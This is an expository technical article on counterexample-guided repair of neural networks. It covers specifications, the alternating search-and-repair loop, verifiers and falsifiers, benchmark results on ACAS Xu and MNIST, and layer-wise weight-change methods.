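# Counterexample-guided repair of neural networks: finding the worst violation, correcting it and repeating

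## Specifications, counterexamples and the repair loop

Counterexample-guided repair corrects a trained neural network so that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a region. One procedure searches for an input on which the network breaks the requirement. A second changes the network's weights until the output on that input is acceptable, and the two alternate until the search proves that no violation remains. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that hardware and software behave as intended. Researchers have tried it on aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers and database indexes.

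Training alone gives no such assurance, because it fits a network to a finite set of examples and a region of inputs usually contains infinitely many points. More testing does not provide it either. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about a collision avoidance system whose earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network's output varies continuously with its input, and no number of test encounters can prove that the network is free of faults at the points in between.

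### Networks, properties and counterexamples

In repair, a neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Most networks in this literature are ReLU networks, which work in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z and computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. Every layer except the output layer then replaces negative results with zero. This operation, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The vector θ contains the entries of all the matrices and offsets, and is called "the weights" for short. The network's output on the input x is net_θ(x).

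*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses an example small enough to compute by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no offsets. On the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons give max(0, 1·3 − 2·4) = 0 and max(0, 2·3 − 1·4) = 2. The outputs are 1·0 − 1·2 = −2 and −1·0 + 1·2 = 2. If the network is a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, it puts this input in class 2.

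Whether a network's output is a mistake depends on what the network is supposed to do. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as a set X of inputs paired with a set Y of outputs that the network may give on them. The network satisfies the property when net_θ(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A specification is a collection of one or more properties, all of which the network has to satisfy.

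Membership of Y is either true or false, so it can't guide a search. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the output set with a satisfaction function, whose value is zero or more when the output is allowed and negative when it is not. Since the output depends on the weights θ and the input x, the function can be written g(θ, x). Suppose the small network should assign the input (3, 4) to class 1. A natural choice for g is the first score minus the second, which here is −2 − 2 = −4, a violation. When several conditions must all hold, g is the smallest of their individual values, and when any one of them is enough, g is the largest.

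A counterexample is an input in X at which g is negative. The most-violating counterexample is the one at which g is lowest. The property holds exactly when the minimum of g over X is zero or more, so checking infinitely many inputs becomes a single minimisation problem, though often a hard one. The definition fixes the sign of g but not its size, so two satisfaction functions for the same property can have different worst violations.

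### Local robustness and the aircraft property φ2

Local robustness is the most familiar property for image classifiers. For an image that the network should assign to class c, it requires that c keep the highest score on every image obtained by changing each pixel by at most a small radius r. These images form a box around the original. The satisfaction function is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class.

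Boetius and colleagues used this property on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.03. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the box has 784 dimensions and 2^784 corners, and even the corners are too many to check one by one. Their network classified 97% of the test images correctly, yet they easily collected 50 groups of 25 training images around which it was not robust. Each group served as one specification, so the guarantee for a repaired network covers only the boxes around its 25 images. They concede that specifications of this size have no practical relevance, and say they chose them so that they could do many repair runs.

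The other standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turning advisories. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small networks replaced the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

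Five inputs describe the encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder, in feet
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier usually chooses the class with the highest.

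Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and the second, φ2, is now often used to test repair methods. Its input set contains the encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In all of these encounters, clear of conflict must not have the highest score. If y₁ is the score for clear of conflict, the satisfaction function is the largest of the other four scores minus y₁. This requirement is weak, because a network can satisfy φ2 and still advise a turn away from a slow aircraft 17 kilometres off, as long as it does not rank clear of conflict last.

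Even so, 35 of the 36 networks to which φ2 applies violated it. Katz and colleagues report that these violations were later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and φ2 covers only networks whose previous advisory was a turn. Repair makes a network conform to the specification as written, but no repair algorithm can determine whether the specification describes a real fault. Boetius and colleagues chose φ2 because more networks violate it than any other ACAS Xu property.

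### Repair as an optimisation problem

Satisfying a property is easy if nothing else matters. A network that ignores its inputs and always gives clear of conflict the lowest score satisfies φ2 perfectly and is useless in the air. Repair therefore needs a second ingredient, a cost J(θ) that measures how much the change of weights damages the network. With it the task reads:

```
minimise    J(θ)
subject to  g(θ, x) ≥ 0   for every x in X
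```

This is a robust optimisation problem, in which the constraint must hold for every value in a set, here X. Mathematicians developed robust optimisation to make decisions that stay sound when the data are uncertain. Since X normally contains infinitely many inputs, the problem has infinitely many constraints on a finite number of weights.

Two choices of J are common. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use the network's original training loss, so that the repaired network still does well by the measure it was trained on. This requires training data. The ACAS Xu data are not public, so the team had to sample inputs uniformly and treat the original network's scores as the right answers. Goldberger and colleagues instead use the distance between the new weights and the old ones, which requires no data. They reason that a smaller change is less likely to disturb behaviour that was already acceptable.

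Their own experiments show the limits of this plausible reasoning. They trained a digit classifier with 100 planted images that carried deliberately odd labels, then computed the smallest change to the output layer that would alter the network's answer on a single planted image. Before the change, the network classified 97% of ordinary digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 87% on average when they measured the size of the change by the largest change to any one weight. When they used the sum of all changes instead, accuracy averaged 94% but dropped to 56% in the worst case. A provably minimal change to the weights can therefore still change the network's behaviour substantially, and the choice of distance measure matters a good deal.

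### The loop

No solver can write down one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs. The repair loop gets round this by keeping a finite list of counterexamples, C, and enforcing the constraint only there:

```
C ← empty list
repeat
    θ  ← weights with the lowest J(θ) such that
         g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in C            (removal step)
    x* ← input in X at which g(θ, x) is lowest   (search)
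    add x* to C
until g(θ, x*) ≥ 0
return θ
```

Each pass through the loop, called a repair step, consists of a removal step followed by a search. In the first pass the list of counterexamples is empty, so the removal step only minimises J. If J is the distance from the original weights, this returns the original network, which is then searched for counterexamples. Old counterexamples stay on the list because correcting a new one could otherwise undo an earlier correction. If the specification has several properties, the search runs once per property and each counterexample adds its own constraint.

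The removal step can work with the finite list C because any weights that satisfy the constraint on all of X also satisfy it on the inputs in C. The step therefore considers every candidate the full problem allows, and possibly more, so the lowest cost it finds can't exceed the lowest cost of the full problem. If the search then establishes that the chosen weights satisfy the constraint everywhere, they are also admissible in the full problem, and no other admissible weights have a lower cost. Whenever the loop stops with a repair, that repair is therefore optimal, as Boetius and colleagues prove. If the removal step finds only a local minimum of the cost, the result is a local minimum of the full problem. If no weights satisfy the constraint even on the inputs in C, no repair exists for that network architecture.

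The argument assumes that both steps do exactly what the pseudocode specifies. For all but very small networks, the removal step is usually further training, which may miss the best weights or fail to find acceptable ones that exist. The search is exact only with certain tools, which take longer to run.

Boetius and colleagues give an example in which both steps can be solved exactly by hand. The network has one weight and one input and computes net_θ(x) = θ − x. The input ranges from 0 to 1, the output must not be negative, and the objective function is |θ|. The satisfaction function is the output itself, so the full problem is to minimise |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1.

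The loop begins with an empty list, so the first removal step minimises |θ| without constraints and gives θ = 0. The satisfaction function is then −x, so every input except x = 0 is a counterexample. The worst is x = 1, where the value is −1, and this input is added to the list. The second removal step minimises |θ| subject to θ − 1 ≥ 0, which gives θ = 1. The satisfaction function is now 1 − x, and its lowest value is 0, at x = 1. No violation is left, so the loop stops after two removal steps.

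Satisfying the single constraint at x = 1 also satisfies the infinitely many others, because a weight large enough for x = 1 is large enough for every smaller input. One constraint was enough because the search returned the worst input. If it had returned x = 0.3, which is also a counterexample at θ = 0, the removal step would have raised the weight only to 0.3 and left every input above 0.3 in violation. The example also makes repair look easier than it can be, because the worst input is x = 1 whatever the weight is. In a network with several layers, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the input set and can move each time the weights change.

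### Where the method comes from

One direct ancestor of counterexample-guided repair is program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented a language in which a programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and the synthesiser completes it to meet the specification. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) generalised the underlying algorithm to concurrent programs as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The synthesiser proposes a completion that works on the inputs collected so far, a checker looks for an input on which the completed program fails, and that input joins the collection. The repair loop for neural networks is almost the same, except that it adjusts weights instead of filling gaps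 in a sketch.

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. The prediction was supposed to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre. The network's typical error was only 0.024 metres, which is very satisfactory by the usual standards, but the tightest bound they could prove on the prediction's distance from the centre was 0.575 metres.

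Pulina and Tacchella's verifier examined a coarser version of the network, whose possible outputs included all the real ones and others besides. It therefore sometimes reported spurious counterexamples, inputs that violated the bound in the coarse version but not in the network itself. They added these inputs to the training data, labelled with the network's own outputs, and retrained after each one. The provable bound tightened to 0.45 metres. When they used correct labels from a simulator instead, one added point brought the bound to 0.4 and a second to 0.355. Ten control networks, each trained with one random extra point in place of the first spurious counterexample, reached bounds between 0.47 and 0.6. This is decent evidence that a verifier's counterexamples are more informative than random data, though it comes from only one very small network. However, adding a counterexample to the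 training set does not guarantee that retraining will correct it, and in some cases Pulina and Tacchella could no longer prove a bound that they had proved before adding a point.

In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues kept a growing list of faulty inputs and computed the smallest change to the weights that corrected all of them at once. Boetius and colleagues credit them with the first version of the loop in its present form. Goldberger's group tried once to repair an ACAS Xu network, but stopped the run after several days, during the check of the third modification. By 2023 many groups had built repair tools around the loop, but nobody had established whether it would always finish. Boetius, Leue and Sutter recast it as robust optimisation to study that question.

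In program synthesis, the loop is guaranteed to end if the set of possible inputs is finite. The current candidate handles every listed counterexample correctly, so each new one must be an input that is not yet on the list. With n possible inputs, the list can grow at most n times. This argument doesn't apply to an interval such as the one from 0 to 1, which contains infinitely many numbers. The inputs to an ACAS Xu network are technically finite because a computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, but five 32-bit numbers have 2^160 combinations, too many for the limit to matter in practice. A useful guarantee for networks needs another reason why the list must stop growing, and Boetius and colleagues found one only for much simpler models, such as linear regression and single neurons.

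## Searching for the input that violates the specification most

The search half of the repair loop holds the weights θ fixed and looks for the input x in X at which g(θ, x) is lowest. Running the network on any input in X gives an upper bound on this minimum, so one negative value proves that the network violates the property. Proving that the property holds requires a lower bound on g over all of X that is zero or more.

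Boetius and colleagues classify search tools by what they guarantee. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it returns none, the property holds. An optimal verifier returns a counterexample with the largest violation, and an early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds. A falsifier is a fast search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

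### Why the minimum is hard to find

For any given input, each hidden neuron of a ReLU network is either active, passing on the number it receives, or inactive, outputting zero. Fixing the state of every neuron makes the network a linear function of the input. Minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and therefore 2^300 combinations of states. Most of these cannot occur for any input, but far too many remain to check one by one.

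Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-hard, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues note. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that shows why. Each network encodes a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses with three true-or-false variables each, which is satisfied when every clause is true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the assignment satisfies the formula. The second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input whose first output is at least 1 and whose second is at most 0 therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

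A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would thus prove that P equals NP. This concerns the worst case, and a particular network may still be easy to verify. Four of the competing tools solved all 100 of these test networks, which encode formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

One exact search method represents the network as linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The problem of minimising a linear expression under these constraints is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and general-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can find its minimum. The step from z to Wz + b is linear, so only the ReLU needs a special construction.

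Let z be the number that enters a neuron and a = max(0, z) the number that leaves it. Because the inputs lie in a box, interval arithmetic applied layer by layer gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for z. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron may be in either state, and the program gets an extra variable d:

```
a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u·d
a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)
d is 0 or 1
```

With d = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then rules out negative z, so the neuron is active. With d = 0, the third line becomes a ≤ 0, which forces a = 0. The second line then gives z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. A neuron whose l is at least zero is always active, and one whose u is at most zero is always inactive, so neither needs a binary variable. Tighter limits can put more neurons in these two groups, which makes the program smaller.

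For φ2, the satisfaction function g is the largest of four score differences, so the solver minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as each of them. For local robustness, g is the smallest of several differences, so the solver runs once for each wrong class, and the lowest result is the minimum of g.

### Branch and bound on a small network

To avoid trying every setting of the binary variables, a solver first relaxes the program by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1. The third and fourth inequalities then allow a to be anything up to u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the straight line from the point z = l, a = 0 to the point z = u, a = u. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this line forms a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. The relaxed program is linear and quick to solve. It allows everything the network can do and more, so its minimum is a lower bound on g.

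Branch and bound uses such relaxations in four steps:

1. Solve the relaxed program on the whole input set, which gives a lower bound. Run the real network on the input that the solver returns, and record g there as the best value so far.
2. If the lower bound is below the best value, split the problem into branches, for example one in which a chosen neuron is active and one in which it is inactive.
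3. Solve the relaxed program in each branch, and update the best value whenever a lower one turns up.
4. Discard every branch whose lower bound is no lower than the best value, since it cannot contain a worse input. Split the remaining branches and continue until none is left.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes max(0, x₁), the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. The sum is x₂ if x₂ is larger than x₁ and x₁ otherwise, so the network outputs the larger input.

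Suppose the output must not exceed 0.8. The satisfaction function g is then 0.8 minus the output, and its true minimum is −0.2, which it reaches whenever either input equals 1. Plain interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each hidden neuron outputs at most 1, so it gives an upper bound of 2 on the output and a lower bound of −1.2 on g.

The relaxation gives a better bound. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so the straight line limits its output to at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding x₁ limits the network's output to at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 1.5, so g cannot fall below −0.7. The real network outputs 1 on that input, which gives g = −0.2. The lowest value found so far is therefore −0.2, and values between −0.7 and −0.2 have not yet been ruled out.

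Splitting on the second neuron closes the gap. If the neuron is active, then x₂ ≥ x₁ and the output is exactly x₂. If it is inactive, the output is exactly x₁. Both inputs are at most 1, so the lower bound is −0.2 in each branch. The search therefore discards both branches, having proved that −0.2 is the minimum.

Some verifiers halve the input box along one input instead of fixing the state of a neuron. If such a tool keeps halving the range of x₁ next to x₁ = 1, its upper bound on the output falls from 3/2 to 4/3, 6/5 and 10/9 but never reaches 1. This is because the line x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron switches state, still runs through every box. Hjort and Rezine therefore cut the input space along such switching lines. On the ACAS Xu networks, their method needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, which halves one input at a time. Each of their cuts requires extra linear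 programs, so the running time may not fall as much as the number of splits.

### Stopping at the first counterexample

An early-exit verifier would have finished this example without any split. It runs the network on x₁ = x₂ = 1, finds −0.2 and stops. The optimal verifier finds the same input at the same point, but then has to prove that no other input is worse. To do this, it works through only the branches whose lower bound is below the best value found. A large network can have very many such branches, because relaxations are loose when many neurons could be in either state.

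The early-exit verifier would have returned a violation of only 0.1 if it had tried x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3 first. As in the earlier example with one weight, worse violations can remain after a mild counterexample is corrected. Boetius and colleagues proved that a repair loop with an early-exit verifier can run forever.

If the property holds, stopping early saves no time because there is no counterexample to find. The verifier has to raise the lower bound to zero or more in every branch. The last search of a successful repair is therefore a full proof with either kind of verifier, and the difference in running time comes from the earlier searches.

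An early-exit verifier can also approach the minimum through repeated runs. If it finds an input where g is negative, it can next look for one where g is below −1, then below −2 if it finds one or −0.5 if it doesn't. Once the minimum is known to lie between two values, ten more runs narrow the gap about a thousandfold. But every run that finds nothing must fully prove that no such input exists, so this method also takes a lot of computation.

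### Falsifiers

The most common falsifier is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random input in X and repeats one update:

```
x ← nearest point in X to (x − η·∇ₓ g(θ, x))
```

Here ∇ₓ g is the gradient of g with respect to the input, which points in the direction of g's fastest increase, and η is a step size. The method changes the input and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training uses the same kind of gradient to change the weights. If a step leaves the box, the method moves each coordinate back to the nearest allowed value. If g becomes negative, it has found a counterexample.

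Each step takes little compute, but the descent can get stuck at a local minimum where g is still positive, and the gradient gives no direction where g is flat. Restarting from several random inputs reduces the risk of getting stuck but doesn't eliminate it. Boetius and colleagues' version, called BIM (basic iterative method), starts from ten random inputs and uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size.

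SpecAttack, the falsifier in the SpecRepair tool, searches globally. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues pass g to an existing optimiser as a black box, so the search works for any network they can run. The optimiser samples points across the input set, connects neighbouring points into a mesh, and starts a local search from each point where g is lower than at the neighbouring points. Boetius and colleagues report that its running time scales well with the size of the network but grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The optimiser is therefore much better suited to an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, than to a digit classifier, which takes 784 pixels.

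A repair loop can combine the two kinds of search. The falsifier supplies counterexamples until it finds no more, and then the verifier runs. Ideally, the verifier runs only once and proves that the repaired network satisfies the specification. In practice, it often finds counterexamples that the falsifier missed, and several more repair steps follow. Adversarial training doesn't use a verifier, so it doesn't prove that the network satisfies the specification.

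Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also considered stopping their optimiser at the first negative value. They found that counterexamples at the minimum led to more successful repairs, though they give no figures. Their remark concerns a falsifier, which can take a few more steps towards the minimum in little time. Searching for the minimum with a verifier can add hours.

### The 2023 comparison of search methods

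Boetius and colleagues tested whether the theoretical advantage of most-violating counterexamples holds in practice. They modified ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that combines bounds on each neuron with mixed-integer programming, to run in two modes. In early-exit mode, Gurobi stops at the first point where g is below a small negative threshold. In optimal mode, it continues until it finds the minimum. For ACAS Xu, ERAN splits the input box and works on several branches in parallel. The early-exit mode stops when any branch yields a counterexample, while the optimal mode searches the whole tree. Because both modes use the same tool, the differences between them are due to the stopping rule.

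The team collected four groups of repair cases:

- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2, one fewer than Katz and colleagues had counted
- the 50 MNIST specifications described earlier, for a small convolutional network
- 100 local robustness specifications for a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles will collide, each covering ten inputs
- 50 networks from database indexes, which predict in which of 304 blocks of a sorted list a number is stored and must not be wrong by more than one block

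Each ACAS Xu or MNIST repair had a three-hour limit, and every other repair had a one-hour limit. The team used the same removal step throughout and had every search tool return a single counterexample, so that no tool gained an advantage by returning more. They repeated the runs ten times and took the median running time, except for ACAS Xu, where the differences were large enough without repetition. They treated running times within 30 seconds of each other as equal.

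On ACAS Xu and MNIST, repair with the optimal verifier took fewer steps more often than not, which fits the idea that worse counterexamples are more informative. The repair still took longer in most cases because the extra search time exceeded the time saved by taking fewer steps. On the two groups of smaller networks, the running times usually differed by less than 30 seconds. For the index networks, the number of repair steps didn't vary.

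The table below shows the success rates. In the last two columns, the falsifier runs first, and the early-exit verifier takes over when the falsifier finds no more counterexamples.

| Repair cases | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82.5% | 100% | no counterexamples found | 100% |
| MNIST | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database indexes | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
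| Collision detection | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The 82.5% corresponds to 28 of the 34 ACAS Xu networks. The other six repairs ran out of time, as did the two MNIST repairs that failed with the optimal verifier. These figures depend on the three-hour limit and the speed of ERAN, and all eight repairs might have succeeded with a faster optimal verifier. The differences in the lower two rows are only one or two cases each, and arose because the removal step sometimes corrected one set of counterexamples but failed on another.

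The choice of search method had little effect on the repaired networks' accuracy. Among the cases that every method repaired, median accuracy was 99.6% for all three methods that worked on ACAS Xu, and between 97.4% and 97.5% on MNIST. For ACAS Xu, accuracy means agreement with the original network's advice on a grid of more than 24 million inputs.

One ACAS Xu network, which the optimal verifier failed to repair in time, is an exception. After repair with SpecAttack, it gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of the grid, compared with 99.5% after repair with the early-exit verifier alone. Both repairs changed the scores by nearly the same small amount on average, 0.16 and 0.17. This suggests that the network's two best scores are almost equal on much of the grid, so a slight shift changes the advice.

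Falsifiers gave the largest speedups, but not in every case. On MNIST, BIM ran about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and could find counterexamples with larger violations. Repair that began with BIM was fastest in 70% of the MNIST cases. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%, SpecAttack in 2% and the optimal verifier in none. In the remaining 2%, the times were too close to identify a fastest method.

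The results were reversed on ACAS Xu, where BIM found no counterexamples and SpecAttack was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier. The whole repair sped up by less than that. SpecAttack sometimes led to more repair steps and sometimes slowed the verifier's final runs. Boetius and colleagues conclude that a falsifier's speed does not by itself determine the speed of repair, and they leave open what else does.

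BIM's failure on ACAS Xu looks like a weakness of that implementation and its settings. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent and found one in 38 of the 47 ACAS Xu cases where one exists. At least 34 of those 47 concern φ2, so SuperSimple must have succeeded on at least 25 networks that violate this property.

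The same competition also included a set of 60 cases with counterexamples that its designers made hard for gradient search to find. The falsifier SuperSimple found none of them, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45.

### What exact verifiers can handle now

The annual competition is the best public measure of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost and check the counterexamples. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the regular part grew to 24 sets with 3,373 cases, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit.

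The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the regular cases. It computes bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. Second place, with 92%, went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the sets show where the limits lie:

| Problem set | Networks | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
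|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 hidden neurons, 5 inputs | 186 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming systems | up to 37 million parameters | 194 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 80% |
| Hard cases from certified training | six convolutional networks | 60 | 63.3% |
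| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 61.5% |

The ACAS Xu networks are no longer hard to verify. Three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. The first verification runs on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The transformers are far smaller, but they contain operations other than ReLU that are harder to bound, and all 3,072 of their input values can vary at once.

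Some of these percentages understate what the tools can do on ordinary inputs. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sets removed the images that a basic method could already verify. The certified-training set is even harder by design. It uses networks trained to be easy to prove robust, but 18 of its 60 cases are questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer within 1,000 seconds. Across 60,000 robustness questions about these networks, α,β-CROWN failed in this way on 5%, and on 14% for one of the networks.

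The tool ACT reported verifying all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other tool, but this result calls for caution. The designers of that set had filtered out cases with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error, NeuralSAT made 94, and an early prototype with a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples made 955. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim that no counterexample exists is worse, because it ends the repair loop and certifies a faulty network. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools supply a checkable proof whenever they claim that no counterexample exists.

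The competition results have two further limits as a guide to repair. First, a specification with 25 images requires 25 searches in every repair step, so a tool that needs two minutes for each would take 50 minutes per step if it ran them one after another. Second, the competition gives full marks for any valid counterexample and nothing extra for the worst one, so its results measure early-exit search. Boetius and colleagues noted in 2023 that optimal verifiers were not widely available, and the competition gives developers no reason to build them.

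### Reusing an earlier proof after the weights change

A repair loop normally starts each search from scratch, even though the removal step may have changed the network only slightly. Incremental verification is meant to reuse the parts of an earlier search that are still valid. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for networks that have been compressed to fit on small devices by rounding weights or removing neurons.

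Their method first verifies the original network with a solver that works through the possible states of the neurons one at a time, as in branch and bound. When a combination of states leads to a contradiction, meaning that no input in X can produce both these states and a violation, the method removes states from the combination as long as the contradiction remains. In their example, a branch that fixes several neurons reduces to the single condition that the first neuron is inactive, which rules out a violation whatever the states of the others.

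The method then checks each of these short combinations against the compressed network. If the contradiction still holds, the new search can skip every branch that contains the combination; otherwise it has to examine those branches again. Skipping is therefore safe however much the weights have changed, although a large change reduces the work saved. Li and Li report that a high proportion of the earlier proof remained usable on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, and that verification became significantly faster.

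Repair is an easier setting than compression in one respect, because the architecture stays the same and every neuron keeps its counterpart. It is harder in two others. Retraining can change all the weights at once, and by more than the rounding of 1.24 to 1.2 in one of Li and Li's examples. Li and Li also start from a finished proof, whereas every search in a repair loop except the last ends with a counterexample. An early-exit verifier that stops after a few branches has found few contradictions to pass on to the next search.

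## Changing the weights to remove the violations found

After N searches, the loop has found counterexamples x₁, ..., x_N, and the removal step must minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for each of them. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and offsets, so many choices of θ usually satisfy a few constraints, and minimising J selects among them.

### Why the problem is hard for a whole network

Optimisation is most reliable when the acceptable solutions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. In a deep network, the set of weights that correct even a single counterexample is generally not convex.

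The small network of Goldberger and colleagues shows why. On the input (3, 4), its hidden neurons output 0 and 2, its scores are −2 and 2, and g is −4 if the right answer is class 1. One repair changes the two weights that lead out of the second hidden neuron from −1 and 1 to zero. Both scores are then 0, and a tie satisfies g ≥ 0. Another repair lowers the two weights that lead into this neuron by 2/7 each, so that it receives 2 − 3·(2/7) − 4·(2/7) = 0 and the scores tie again. Applying half of each repair gives the network halfway between the two repaired ones. There the neuron outputs 1, its outgoing weights are −0.5 and 0.5, and g is −1, which still violates g ≥ 0.

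Further training can miss the best weights because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, and because each ReLU adds a kink.

### When the problem becomes linear

If only the output layer may change, this difficulty disappears. The hidden neurons' outputs at each counterexample are then constant, so the scores are linear in the output weights. In the small network, let v and w be the changes to the second hidden neuron's two output weights. The scores become 2(−1 + v) and 2(1 + w), so g = −4 + 2v − 2w, and the constraint is v − w ≥ 2. The other two output weights don't matter, since the first hidden neuron outputs 0.

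If J is the largest change to any single weight, this problem is a linear program, and its solution is v = 1 and w = −1. If J is the sum of the squared changes, the problem is a quadratic program, which has the same solution in this example. Solvers quickly find the true minimum of both kinds of program. A linear regression model has no hidden layers, so Boetius and colleagues could repair such models with quadratic programming.

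The property must be linear too. Local robustness qualifies because the correct class must score higher than every other class, and each comparison adds one linear inequality. φ2 does not quite qualify because it holds if any one of four scores is at least as high as the score for "clear of conflict". The solver must therefore also choose which of the four will meet this condition for each counterexample. That choice requires binary variables, as in the mixed-integer programs used for search.

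Changing only the output layer limits which violations a repair can remove. The small network's hidden neurons output the same values, 0 and 2, for the inputs (2, 2) and (3, 4). The output layer therefore can't treat the two inputs differently, and no change to it can put one firmly in class 1 and the other firmly in class 2.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) also reduces the repair of hidden layers to a linear program. It uses a "decoupled" network with two copies of the weights. One copy determines which neurons are active, and the other computes their values. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, no neuron switches state, so the output is linear in the changes. The method finds a provably minimal repair for a finite set of points, whatever the activation function. However, the repaired network is no longer an ordinary network, so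 verifiers built for ordinary networks need adapting before they can check it.

### Asking a verifier for the smallest change

Goldberger and colleagues keep the ordinary architecture and change one layer, possibly a hidden one. They swap the roles of inputs and weights. The counterexample is fixed, so the layers before the changed one produce constants. The unknown weight changes can then serve as the inputs of a new network that an existing verifier can search.

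Let w₁ to w₄ be the changes to the four weights in the first layer of the small network. On the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons output max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2), and the output layer is unchanged. The verifier checks whether some choice of w₁ to w₄ between −δ and δ makes the first score at least as high as the second. If it finds one, those changes are a repair. If it proves that none exists, every repair of this layer must change at least one weight by more than δ.

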